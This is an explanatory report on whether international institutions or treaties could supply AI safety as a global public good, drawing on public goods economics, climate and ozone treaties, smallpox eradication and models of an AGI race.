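# Global public goods and world government: whether international institutions could supply AI's public goods to everyone

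## What a global public good is, and why AI raises the question

A global public good benefits people in most of the world, is not used up when people use it, and cannot easily be withheld from those who do not pay. A stable climate is the usual example. The eradication of smallpox is another, because it protects every country, including those that did not help pay for the vaccination campaign. Economists first developed the idea for single countries, where a government can tax everyone and spend the money on street lights or an army. The world has no such government, so global public goods depend on what separate states choose to do.

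Scientists and officials now apply the term to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to AI safety, meaning the knowledge and practices that keep AI systems from doing serious harm. In 2024, researchers at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Venice issued the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. The reasoning, as it appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, is that loss of human control over advanced AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that nobody yet has the science to prevent this.

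Suppose researchers in one country develop a reliable test for whether an AI model has a hidden dangerous ability, and publish it. The work may have taken years and a lot of money. Once the paper is out, a laboratory in Brazil can run the test without making it any less available to a laboratory in Korea, and the research's funders have no practical way to stop either of them. Countries with no AI laboratories also benefit, because the models their citizens use become safer.

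*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company that pays for AI safety work shares the benefit with everyone else, so companies and countries have a reason to wait for somebody else to do it. Economists call this free riding. Rivals may still share some safety work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a scientific meeting in Singapore, compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards. The comparison covers only "certain" safety advances, those that give their owner little competitive edge. Developers might well keep a safety test to themselves if it also showed how to build a more powerful model.

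### Four kinds of goods

This theory classifies goods mainly by two properties. A good is nonrival if one person's or country's use of it leaves no less for others. It is excludable if its supplier can, at reasonable cost, keep out those who do not pay or do not qualify. A good can have both properties, either one alone, or neither, which gives four kinds of goods.

| Kind of good | Rival? | Excludable? | Everyday example | Global example |
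|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A smartphone | A cross-border oil reserve |
| Club good | No | Yes | A cinema | A satellite network |
| Common-pool good | Yes | No | Groundwater | Ocean fish stocks |
| Public good | No | No | Street lighting | A stable climate |

The everyday examples come from a United Nations University report, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), and the global ones from Blomquist and colleagues. Public goods also differ in reach. In *What Are Global Public Goods?*, Chin (2021) gives a fireworks display as an example of a local public good, since anyone within sight can enjoy it, and defence as an example of a national one.

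Stinckwich and colleagues, following the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, stress that rivalry and excludability are matters of degree. A cinema is nonrival only until its seats run out, and fishing fleets can be kept off a stretch of ocean if somebody pays for enough patrol boats.

In *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, Kaul, Conceição and colleagues argue that people often choose whether a good is public or private, and sometimes reverse that choice. They report that when an earlier book on the subject came out, readers most often asked who decides whether a good should be public or private. The safety test, for example, is a club good while the laboratory keeps it secret and shares it only with partners, but becomes a public good if the laboratory publishes it.

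The same authors use the word "good" both for things, such as a legal framework, and for conditions, such as a healthy environment. In AI, the published test is a thing that one laboratory can supply to the whole world. A low risk of catastrophe from AI is a condition, and it depends on whether developers everywhere run the test and act on what they find, so no laboratory can supply it alone. People who call AI safety a global public good sometimes mean things like the test and sometimes mean the low risk.

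### Where the idea came from

The economist Paul Samuelson expressed the idea mathematically in a 1954 paper. With an ordinary good such as bread, the amounts that individuals consume add up to the total, so X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. With what Samuelson called a collective consumption good, each person consumes the whole of it, so x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ = X. These equations capture nonrivalry but leave out exclusion. Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* traces the two-part definition to another economist, Richard Musgrave, in 1969, rather than to Samuelson, whom textbooks generally credit. It traces the four-way table to a 1973 textbook by Musgrave and Musgrave. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) extended the argument about free riding from public spending to all kinds of collective action.

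Charles Kindleberger applied the concept to the world economy, and the title of his 1986 paper, *International Public Goods without International Government*, sums up the problem. The United Nations Development Programme then brought the term into diplomacy with two volumes edited by Inge Kaul and others. The first, *Global Public Goods* (Kaul, Grunberg and Stern, 1999), argued that much of what governments funded as aid, such as work on the ozone hole, HIV and financial volatility, was "global housekeeping" in which the whole world had an interest, rather than poverty relief. The second, published in 2003, examined how such goods are produced and paid for.

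The term has become looser as its use has spread. Long and Woolley (2009), in *Global Public Goods*, complain that UN writers have applied it to everything from market efficiency to humanitarian rights and have never defined it well. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to AI. Blomquist and colleagues say that treating AI safety as a global public good would require safety knowledge and practices to "be universally accessible". An economist who calls street lighting a public good is describing how light behaves, but calling AI safety one is partly a description and partly a demand that it be available to everyone. Readers therefore have to check which of the two a given argument relies on.

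### The consent rule

Within a country, governments deal with free riding by taxing people whether or not they individually agree. Musgrave explained why compulsion is needed in a 1939 footnote, which Desmarais-Tremblay quotes. If a large number of people pay for a public service, any one of them can gain by paying less, because that won't noticeably reduce the service. If they all reason this way, the service shrinks. In 1941 Musgrave added that nobody should expect a unanimous vote to pay for a collective good, and that a state that insisted on unanimity would end up doing nothing. It couldn't redistribute income either, he argued, because those who stood to lose would vote against it.

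No one can do this to countries, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. This report calls that principle the consent rule. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls the resulting problem the "Westphalian dilemma", after the Treaty of Westphalia of 1648, to which he traces three ideas: states are sovereign, they are equal in law, and they run their internal affairs without interference from other states. The consent rule follows from these ideas, and Nordhaus cites article 34 of the 1969 Vienna treaty in support of it. International law therefore rests on agreements that are "essentially voluntary", an arrangement Musgrave thought hopeless as a way to run a single country.

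A global public good may be identical to a national one, except that nobody has the authority to make everyone pay for it. A strong national government could order every AI company on its territory to run the safety test, and could fine those that refused. To get the same result worldwide, governments would need a treaty, and any country could stay out. A country that did so would still enjoy most of the reduction in risk that the others had paid for, while its own companies would save the cost of testing and perhaps get their products to market sooner.

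The rule is less paralysing than the unanimity Musgrave had in mind, because willing states can go ahead without the others, and they often do. Nordhaus counts more than 200,000 treaties and actions registered with the UN, but this is weak evidence about public goods in particular, since a great many treaties deal with matters from which outsiders are easy to exclude. He explains the success of trade agreements and military alliances largely by the fact that they work as clubs, whose members contribute because they would otherwise lose access to markets or protection. Countries that don't contribute can't be excluded from the benefits of a safer climate or, it seems, of a lower risk of AI catastrophe. Nordhaus writes that no mechanism, "either market or governmental", can deal with global public goods effectively. This is too strong even by the standards of the same article, which proposes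 a club of countries that would put tariffs on the goods of those that stayed outside.

### Getting a good made and getting it to people

Supplying a good to all of humanity requires both coordination and distribution. Coordination means getting states to act together to produce the good, including agreeing on how much to make and who pays. Distribution means getting the good, or its benefit, to the people who are supposed to have it. People arguing about AI institutions often conflate the two.

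During the COVID-19 pandemic, world leaders used the term "global public good", which describes a coordination problem, to argue about distribution. Devex's *The return of global public goods* reported that in the spring of 2020 they repeatedly used it to insist on fair access to any future vaccine that their money helped to develop. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, used it four times in under five minutes. By the strict definition, a dose of vaccine is a private good, because only one person can use it and a supplier can easily withhold it. The knowledge of how to make the vaccine is nonrival. Getting that knowledge produced was a coordination problem, but solving it did not settle whose citizens would get the first billion doses.

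For Kaul and colleagues, providing a global public good begins with political decisions about which goods to produce, how to shape them, how much to make and how to share the net benefits. Financing and management come afterward. How a good is shaped can matter as much as whether it exists. Kaul and colleagues mention procedures for handling international financial crises, which have at times burdened borrowers more than lenders, and financial standards that a limited number of countries wrote and others had to follow. A global rulebook for AI might reduce the danger for everyone, but it could easily favor the countries that drafted it.

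AI already shows a gap between making a public good and delivering it. The UN system promotes "digital public goods", which are open software, data, AI systems and content that meet a published standard and serve the UN's development goals. This is a certification scheme, and it covers less than the economists' category of public goods. In a foreword to the report by Stinckwich and colleagues, Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes that no AI system has won formal recognition under the standard, though according to the report's own summary "very few" meet it. Marwala explains that an open licence lets anyone use a model, but running it well takes data, computing power and trained people, which many potential users lack.

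In the report's survey of 37 people, respondents in countries less prepared for AI put relatively more weight on free access, models that work in local languages, and training. A sample this small is only suggestive, but their priorities are plausible. A hospital without reliable electricity gains little from the right to download a diagnostic model.

Which of the two jobs is harder depends on the good. If international cooperation prevented an AI catastrophe, a farmer in Malawi who had never used a computer would benefit automatically, so nearly all the difficulty lies in coordination. With an AI tutor or a diagnostic model, the hard part is more often getting it to people who cannot pay, since a company may build it for commercial reasons without any treaty. An institution designed for one of these jobs may be of little use for the other.

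The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the institution people most often propose as a model for AI. It checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. It also helps its members use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming, so its work involves both coordination and distribution.

The central question is whether an agency like this, or any other arrangement that states are free to refuse, could supply AI's public goods to everyone. The alternative would be a world government, a single authority that could make, fund and enforce rules for all states without each one's consent.

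## Why separate states supply too little

States that are free not to contribute will still supply some of a global public good, because each benefits from its own contribution. But they will supply less than would be best for them all. Economists have estimated the shortfall and worked out which kinds of treaty can reduce it.

### What a single state leaves out

Samuelson's 1954 paper also gave a rule for how much of a collective good to supply. A baker should keep baking until the last loaf costs as much to make as it is worth to the one person who eats it. With a public good, everybody benefits from the same unit, so the unit's value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. Supply should therefore grow until

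MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to country 1, or the value to that country of one more unit, and MC is the marginal cost, or what that unit costs to produce. Economists call the equation Samuelson's condition. A government acting alone counts only its own benefit, so it stops adding units where that benefit equals the marginal cost. Since each extra unit usually costs more than the last, it supplies less than the amount that satisfies the condition.

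Suppose ten equal states pay for AI safety research and publish the results. Each unit of research is worth 1 to every state, whoever paid for it. Supplying g units costs a state g²/2, so its marginal cost is g, which rises as it supplies more. Each state's payoff is the total research supplied by all ten, minus its own cost.

Acting alone, each state supplies 1 unit, because any further unit would cost it more than the benefit of 1 it receives. The ten states together supply 10 units, and each gets a net benefit of 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. Under Samuelson's condition, each state would keep supplying units until its marginal cost reached 10, the combined benefit of one unit to all ten states. Each would then supply 10 units, for a total of 100, and get a net benefit of 100 − 50 = 50.

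In this example, every state would be about five times better off if all ten cooperated, but each does best by supplying 1 unit whatever the other nine do. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, although all of them would gain if they all cooperated. *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad 2024) uses a more general version of the same model.

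Larger countries have more reason to act, and Nordhaus works out how much each would do about climate change. A country with a share θ of the world economy suffers roughly a share θ of the damage, so it makes only that fraction of the effort that would be best for the world. The average of these fractions, weighted by each country's size, is the sum of the squared shares, θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ², which economists use as an index of concentration. For ten equal countries the index is 10 × 0.1², or 10%, which matches the 10 units out of 100 above. For actual national incomes it is about 12%.

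The formula assumes that countries differ only in size, which is untrue, but a more detailed climate model with 12 regions gave 11%. In 2015, Nordhaus considered the calculation a reasonable first description of what governments were doing about the climate.

### Why coalitions stay small

Suppose m of the ten states form a coalition and choose whatever is best for the members together. Each member now counts the benefit to all m, so it supplies m units, while every outsider still supplies 1.

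If one member leaves, the m − 1 who remain have one fewer beneficiary to count, so each cuts its supply by one unit and the leaver loses m − 1 units of research. The leaver also goes back to supplying 1 unit, which saves it (m − 1)²/2 after subtracting the benefit it got from its own extra research. In a coalition of two, a leaver would lose 1 and save 0.5, so it stays. In a coalition of three, it would lose 2 and save 2, so it is indifferent. In a coalition of four, it would lose 3 and save 4.5, so it leaves.

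| Members | Total supplied by all ten states | Payoff to a member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

The larger the coalition, the better its members do and the more each could gain by leaving. A coalition of three raises total supply from 10 to only 16. The seven states outside it get 15.5 each, compared with 11.5 for each member, so they have little reason to join.

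When Nordhaus lets several coalitions form at once, ten equal countries sort themselves into five pairs. Each country supplies 2 units, and the total of 20 is twice what they would supply alone but only a fifth of the ideal. He suggests that China and the United States may have formed such a pair with their 2014 climate agreement.

Harstad points out that some real coalitions are much larger than three, and that other assumptions about costs and benefits can give quite different numbers. But the underlying problem does not depend on the exact number. Nordhaus reports that climate models that represent countries more realistically also produce coalitions that are either small or do little more than their members would have done anyway.

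### Penalties on outsiders

A large coalition can last if the penalty for staying out is high enough. Suppose all ten states have signed a treaty to supply g units each, and that if one quits, the other nine keep up their contributions. The quitter goes back to 1 unit and gains (g − 1)²/2. If the treaty requires only 2 units each, the gain is 0.5, so a penalty of 0.5 is enough to keep everyone in. If it requires the full 10, the penalty has to be 40.5.

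A treaty between those extremes, for 5 units each, needs a penalty of 8, about a fifth of what the full treaty needs. It gives each state a payoff of 37.5, which achieves roughly 70% of the possible gain from cooperation. In this example, negotiators who can arrange only a modest penalty would do better to settle for half the ideal amount than to sign a full treaty that collapses.

Nordhaus tested such penalties in a model of 15 regions. The members of his climate club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He tried four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%. No region joined at a zero tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25 a ton, a tariff of 3% was enough to secure all the possible gains, and at $50 a tariff of 5% secured nearly all of them.

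The club mostly failed when the target carbon price was $100. Cutting emissions that far was so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariff, which left few members to impose it. At mid-range tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target.

In one of his calculations, with a carbon price of $25 and the other rich countries already in, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining a club that had no tariff. If the club penalized non-members with a 4% tariff, the United States would gain $44.1 billion by joining, partly because it would escape the tariff and partly because it would collect tariffs from others.

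In Nordhaus's model, a small tariff also tends to benefit the country that imposes it, so members have no reason not to impose one. The benefit depends on countries outside the club not retaliating, which is a generous assumption. Nordhaus proposes amending trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. But under the consent rule, states would have to agree to those amendments, including some states that the tariffs were meant to punish.

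### Treaties that enforce themselves

Nobody can reliably force states to keep a treaty, so the treaty has to give them reasons to join, comply and punish violators. Economists call such a treaty self-enforcing. Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, built two models of such treaties. In both, when many countries shared the resource, the treaty did little better than countries acting alone.

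In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett explained that deterring a country from quitting is difficult because the punishment has to be both severe and credible. It is severe if the country would rather cooperate than suffer it, and credible if the countries that have to impose it are better off doing so than not.

If one of the ten states quits the full treaty and the other nine then do what is best for themselves, each of the nine cuts its supply from 10 units to 9. This response is credible because it raises their payoffs from 41 to 41.5 each. But the quitter still gets 81.5, compared with 50 as a member. If the nine went back to 1 unit each, the quitter would get only 9.5. That threat is severe but not credible, because carrying it out would also leave each of the nine with 9.5 instead of 41.5.

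With only two states, the problem goes away. Under a treaty, each would supply 2 units and get a payoff of 2. If one quit and dropped to 1 unit, the other would do best to do the same, leaving the quitter with a payoff of 1.5. Barrett's example is the United States and Canada cleaning up the Great Lakes, where each country has good reason to stop if the other does.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules work largely because trade disputes tend to be between two parties. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and it kept them after WTO panels ruled against it. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes how the European Union then prepared its own tariffs, as WTO rules allowed, and aimed them at politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were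 due to begin. The EU had its own reason to retaliate because it had lost sales. When a country contributes too little to a global public good, the harm is spread across all countries, and usually none of them loses enough to make punishing it worthwhile.

Treaty designers can get around this by using a penalty from another area, usually trade. If most countries belong to a treaty and refuse to trade with those outside it, each country will want to be a member. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, notes that joining then becomes a coordination game, in which each party wants to do what the others are doing.

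Threats to restrict trade have not always worked. Members of the Atlantic tuna treaty have restricted trade with countries that undermine its catch limits, so their threat was credible. But the treaty had only about 35 parties in 2006, and a country shut out of their markets could sell its fish at home or elsewhere.

In another case, negotiators changed what they required of ships. From the 1920s they tried to limit the amount of oil that tankers flushed into the sea, but they had no good way to monitor or enforce the limits. In the 1970s the MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks instead. Inspectors can easily check for these tanks, and ports can turn away ships that lack them. Each port that did so gave shipowners another reason to install the tanks. By late 2003 the treaty covered almost 97% of the world's shipping tonnage.

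### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 deal with gases that do the same harm wherever they are released. Montreal protects the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In its first version, members promised to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals by 1999. They also agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, both in these chemicals and in products containing them. The treaty would take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

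These provisions gave countries a reason to join besides protecting the ozone layer. A country outside the treaty would still benefit from that protection but would lose much of its trade in the chemicals. Barrett argues that the threat to restrict trade was credible because production would otherwise have moved to non-members, and members were better off preventing this.

Poorer countries needed a further incentive because they had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer, which was thinning most near the poles, and had more urgent uses for their money. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. By the time of Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, the resulting fund had raised $1.6 billion with no serious problem of non-payment, and the treaty was eliminating almost 100 chemicals.

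The fund probably could not have done this without the trade restrictions. Barrett argues that payments alone barely change what a treaty can sustain, because the treaty must then get rich countries to pay as well as cut. Nordhaus is warier still, because however money is divided among three countries, two of them can agree to take more and leave the third with less. The Montreal Protocol may have avoided this problem because it tied payments to the costs of complying, which left less to haggle over.

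The Kyoto Protocol set industrial countries a target of cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average between 2008 and 2012. Barrett says that a climate treaty must get countries to join, comply and make deep cuts, and that Kyoto did none of these. The United States stayed out. China and India joined, but the treaty did not require them to cut anything. Russia and Ukraine had targets far above their emissions, which had collapsed along with Soviet industry, so they had spare allowances to sell.

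Members with more demanding targets were missing them. In 2005, excluding changes in forests and land use, Canada was 31 percentage points above its target, New Zealand 25 and Japan 13. The penalty for missing a target was a tougher limit in the next period, but a country could demand a generous limit as a condition of taking part in that period. If it ignored the penalty, it faced no further consequences. Even if every country had joined and complied, the world's emissions would have kept rising.

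Almost every country belongs to the earlier climate treaty, the Framework Convention of 1992, and Barrett describes compliance with it as perfect. But the treaty does not require anyone to reduce emissions. We would expect this from the ten-state example, since countries don't have much reason to leave a treaty that requires little of them.

It is hard to say how much of the Montreal Protocol's success was due to its design, because CFCs were a small part of the economy and industry found cheap substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that carrying out the treaty would bring the United States benefits worth 65 times the cost even if no other country did anything, so the US government needed little persuading. For climate change, Barrett cites an estimate that the best policy for the whole world would bring benefits worth only about three times its cost.

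Barrett replies that Montreal became more demanding over time, and that its trade restrictions kept countries in as the cost rose. That is plausible, but we cannot tell how much design and cost each mattered from two treaties that differ in both. Barrett also doubts that trade restrictions could have rescued Kyoto. Almost every product takes energy to make, so the restrictions would have had to cover most of world trade, and either nobody would have believed in them or they would have wrecked the trading system. His wider review of treaties, as Nordhaus summarises it, found very few that got countries to do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway. Those few all used penalties from outside the problem the treaty addressed.

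### Repeated dealings, side benefits and matching

So far the states in the example have chosen only once. Real governments meet year after year, and one that cheats may lose the others' cooperation in later years. Suppose the ten states supply 10 units each every year, and that if one cheats, all of them go back to 1 unit each for good. A state that cheats gets 90.5 in the first year and 9.5 in every later year, instead of a steady 50. It gains nothing by cheating if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's, as most governments presumably do.

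This assumes that the other states are sure to notice cheating. If they detect it with probability q, then in Harstad's version of the calculation a state must value next year's payoff at no less than 1/(1 + q) of this year's. With a 25% chance of detection, the minimum is 80%.

The larger problem is that the threat of permanent collapse is still not credible. After one state cheats, the other nine would do far better to start cooperating again than to harm themselves by refusing forever. One of the two models in Barrett's 1994 article already accounted for this by letting countries deal with one another repeatedly but ruling out threats they would later want to renegotiate.

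Contributing may also bring a state side benefits of its own. For example, a safety method that its researchers develop might make its own AI products more reliable. Suppose each unit is worth an extra 5 to the state that supplies it. Acting alone, each state now supplies 6 units instead of 1, and the ideal rises from 10 to 15. The gap is still 9 units per state, but the ten states now supply 40% of the ideal amount instead of 10%. Side benefits of this size would raise supply more than a coalition of three states would. But they do not make large coalitions more stable, because a state that leaves can keep its side benefits.

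States can also offer to match one another's contributions. If each of the ten were certain that the other nine would supply exactly as much as it did, every unit it paid for would bring it 10 units of research, and it would supply the full 10. But the offer works only if the others would really cut back when one state did, and with ten states, cutting back would again harm the states that did it.

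Europe has several times offered to do more about climate change if other countries did the same. In 1992 it offered to adopt a carbon and energy tax if other rich countries did too, and it dropped the idea when they refused. Before Kyoto it offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others would, and settled for 8%. In 2007 it promised a 20% cut, or 30% if other industrial countries matched it. Barrett wrote in 2008 that this record was not encouraging.

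### Where AI fits the model badly

The model suits published safety research fairly well once it allows for side benefits, though contributions to some other AI-related goods do not simply add up. It suits restraint much less well, such as when a government makes its companies hold back a powerful new AI system until it has passed safety tests. In the ten-state example, a contributing state gives up only the cost of its contribution. A state whose companies lead in AI would also give up income and perhaps military strength, and this private advantage could be worth even more while its rivals were holding back. The temptation to quit a full treaty would then be greater than 40.5, and a penalty designed for an ordinary public good would be too small.

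A government that refuses to slow down mainly for fear of being overtaken may, however, be quite willing to slow down if its rivals do too, because their restraint makes its own less risky. Barrett describes a similar possibility in a footnote about pollution. If each country's efforts lower the cost of the others' efforts, every country does more as the others do more, and the situation is no longer a prisoners' dilemma. States in this position would need penalties less than a reliable way to check on one another.

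Whether reassurance would be enough depends on what a state could gain by breaking the agreement. If a few months' head start would bring a lasting advantage, knowing that everyone else had stopped would make it more tempting to continue. If the lead would be brief, or the government thought the danger to its own people was serious, it would have much less reason to cheat. Governments may well disagree about which of these is true, and whether a treaty holds depends on what they believe, even if they are wrong.

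AI development may also involve fewer countries than climate change does. A coalition of three achieves very little among ten equal states, but it could achieve a lot if its members were home to most of the companies able to build the most capable AI models. The members would still decide how careful to be based on the benefit to themselves, without counting the safety of people in other countries. If they had 40% of the world's stake in avoiding a catastrophe, then by Nordhaus's reasoning they would make about 40% of the effort that would be best for everyone.

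## Which AI-related goods are public goods, and how each is produced

The ten-state example assumed that contributions add up, so a unit of research was equally useful whichever state supplied it. Many public goods work differently. A dike protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch does, and a vaccine needs only one successful inventor. Economists use the term "aggregation rule" for the way contributions combine. The rule affects how far states fall short of the ideal and where extra effort would help most.

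### How contributions combine

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) compared simply adding up contributions with two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule the smallest contribution sets the total, and under the best-shot rule the largest does. In *Global Public Goods*, a presentation to the United Nations, Sandler (2023) adds several more, including the threshold rule, under which a good brings no benefit until contributions pass a certain amount, as with an early-warning system for tsunamis.

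Suppose five states make safety efforts of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2.

| Rule | Total supplied | Where one more unit would help |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 34 | In any state |
| Weakest link | 2 | Only in the state supplying 2 |
| Best shot | 9 | Only in the state supplying 9 |
| Threshold of 40 | 0 | Nowhere, until the states find six more |

Under the weakest-link rule, 24 of the 34 units have no effect because the four stronger states supply more than the weakest. Five more units from the weakest state would raise the overall level of the good from 2 to 7. Under the best-shot rule, those five units would have no effect, and neither would an extra unit from a state supplying 8.

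Each rule also gives states different incentives. Take the ten equal states again, where a unit is worth 1 to each state and supplying g units costs g²/2. When contributions added up, each state supplied 1 unit, while the ideal was 10 each. Under the weakest-link rule, each state is still willing to supply 1 unit, but that is now also the ideal. If all ten went up to 2 units, each would gain 1 and pay an extra 1.5. No state can free ride, because cutting back lowers the amount every state receives, including itself.

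The states can still do badly if they distrust each other. A state that expects one of the others to supply only half a unit does best to supply half a unit as well, so all ten can keep supplying only that much. Real states are also unequal, and some cannot afford to supply as much as the others. The others could pay to help them, but Sandler notes that free riding then returns, since each would prefer somebody else to pay.

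Under the best-shot rule, one of the ten states supplies 1 unit and gets a payoff of 0.5, while the nine that do nothing get 1 each. Every state would prefer to be one of the nine, but if they all wait, they all get nothing. Game theorists call this a chicken game. Ideally, one state would supply 10 units, but a state acting alone has no reason to supply that much.

Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply tends to be much milder under the weakest-link rule than under simple addition, and worse under the best-shot rule. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in experiments where players contributed in turn, and the results strongly supported the theory. Governments might behave differently from experimental subjects.

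Best-shot goods tend to get produced when one country wants them badly enough. Barrett considers goods that arrive all at once, such as the knowledge of how to make a vaccine. If the country that gains most would gain more than the whole cost, that country or somebody in it will probably pay. The March of Dimes, an American charity, funded research on both polio vaccines, which people all over the world now use. If no single country would gain enough but all of them together would, they have to pool their money, as European countries did in 1953 to create the physics laboratory CERN.

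When a good is produced only once contributions reach a threshold, a state's decision to contribute depends on how close the others have come to it. Suppose each unit costs 1 and reaching the threshold of 40 is worth 10 to every state. If the five states are already supplying 34, any of them would gain by paying for the last six. If they are supplying only 20, none would pay for the other 20 alone. The Montreal Protocol helped with this problem by taking effect only once enough countries had ratified it, so a country could commit without the risk of acting almost alone.

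### Smallpox

Disease eradication is the clearest weakest-link good. As long as one country still has the disease, the others have to keep vaccinating. When Barrett wrote in 2006, smallpox was the only disease that had been eradicated. Earlier campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had failed.

In 1967 smallpox killed between 1.5 and 2 million people. Barrett reports that eradicating it was worth about $1.35 billion a year. At least $1 billion of this went to developing countries, mainly through lives saved, and $350 million went to industrial countries, which had already eliminated smallpox at home and could now stop vaccinating. Foreign assistance to the campaign totaled $98 million. At a discount rate of 3%, the benefits were worth $45 billion, 459 times the assistance.

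That ratio excludes what the infected countries spent themselves, which Barrett estimates was two-thirds of the cost of eliminating the disease within their borders. Including all of that spending would lower the ratio to about 150, though those countries would have spent some of the money on vaccination anyway.

While smallpox survived abroad, a country that had eliminated it still had to guard against its return. But once every other country had eliminated it, the last one could end vaccination for good by eliminating it too. Barrett concludes that eradication was a coordination game, in which countries needed no threat of punishment to take part.

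Smallpox eradication still nearly failed. Some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease, and rich countries were slow to help. The World Health Organization (WHO) could require its members to pay only about a third of the foreign assistance. The rest depended on voluntary contributions, which trickled in even when smallpox survived only in the Horn of Africa. Eradication saved the United States alone $150 million a year, so even if it had paid for all the assistance itself, it would have saved more than it spent within a year. Barrett suspects that governments did not understand what they stood to gain. The campaign's success may also have depended on a break in Sudan's civil war, which the WHO had no power to arrange.

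The smallpox campaign also needed best-shot goods. Somebody had to establish that no animal carried the disease, and one good answer was enough for everyone. The campaign against yellow fever ended after researchers found that disease in monkeys.

### Whether AI safety has a weakest link

Blomquist and colleagues sort AI safety work in a similar way. They apply the weakest-link rule to basic safety capabilities and monitoring, since unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. They apply the best-shot rule to breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as intended). They treat shared standards for assessing safety as a sum of many countries' efforts, and warn that developers may move to places with lighter rules. But if they can, the lightest rules matter most, so these standards look more like a weakest-link good.

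One of the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made the same point about companies, saying that reckless work at any AI developer threatens the employees of all the others.

The weakest-link rule is too strict if taken literally. Suppose five developers each build a system that could cause a global catastrophe, with independent risks of 1% for four of them and 10% for the fifth. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 13.5%. Halving the fifth developer's risk lowers it to 8.7%, while eliminating one careful developer's risk lowers it only to 12.7%. Reducing the careless developer's risk does the most good, but reducing the others' risks also helps. The milder "weaker-link" rule on Sandler's list fits this case better.

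Most countries have no company that could build such a system, so supplying this good does not depend on them. Preventing deliberate misuse depends on more countries, since people can misuse a widely available model almost anywhere.

The comparison with smallpox is limited because the weak links in that campaign were mostly poor countries that would gain from eradication but couldn't afford their part of it. With AI, the weakest link could be a rich company or a powerful state that has the resources to be careful but prefers to move fast, and aid and training would do little to change that preference.

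Several recent models treat this as a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do essentially all economically useful mental work that people do. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), the developer that gets there first and the one that follows have these expected payoffs:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

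V is the value of AGI, S is the follower's share of it, and I is the leader's cost. π is the probability that the system is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research before launch. D is the damage each developer suffers if the system is unsafe. Because D is the same in both lines, it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following.

With V = 10, S = 0.2, π = 0.9, D = 100 and I = 1, the leader's expected payoff is −3.8 and the follower's is −8.2. Both would be better off if nobody built the system, because each would then get zero. But a developer that thinks somebody will build it would rather be first, however large the shared damage is.

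In a race like this, the safety of whichever system launches first matters most. A developer that spends less time on safety is more likely to be first, so the result tends towards the weakest-link rule. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that such a self-defeating race happens only above a critical market size, and that consolidation among firms can sometimes help.

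These models do not yet amount to a theory of AI safety as a public good. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also models an AGI race, assumes two identical players and fixes how quickly safety research produces results. The players therefore cannot choose to invest more in safety, which is the contribution that public goods theory is about.

How closely AI follows the weakest-link rule also depends on defence. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the Australian minister Andrew Leigh published by the Australian Treasury, treats the risk of extinction as a balance between dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Developers gain profit or strategic advantage from capability, while much of the benefit of defence goes to rivals and future generations. If one country's defensive tools could protect everybody, they could make up for some carelessness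 elsewhere, and avoiding catastrophe would be partly a best-shot good. Nobody knows how well such defences would work against the most capable systems.

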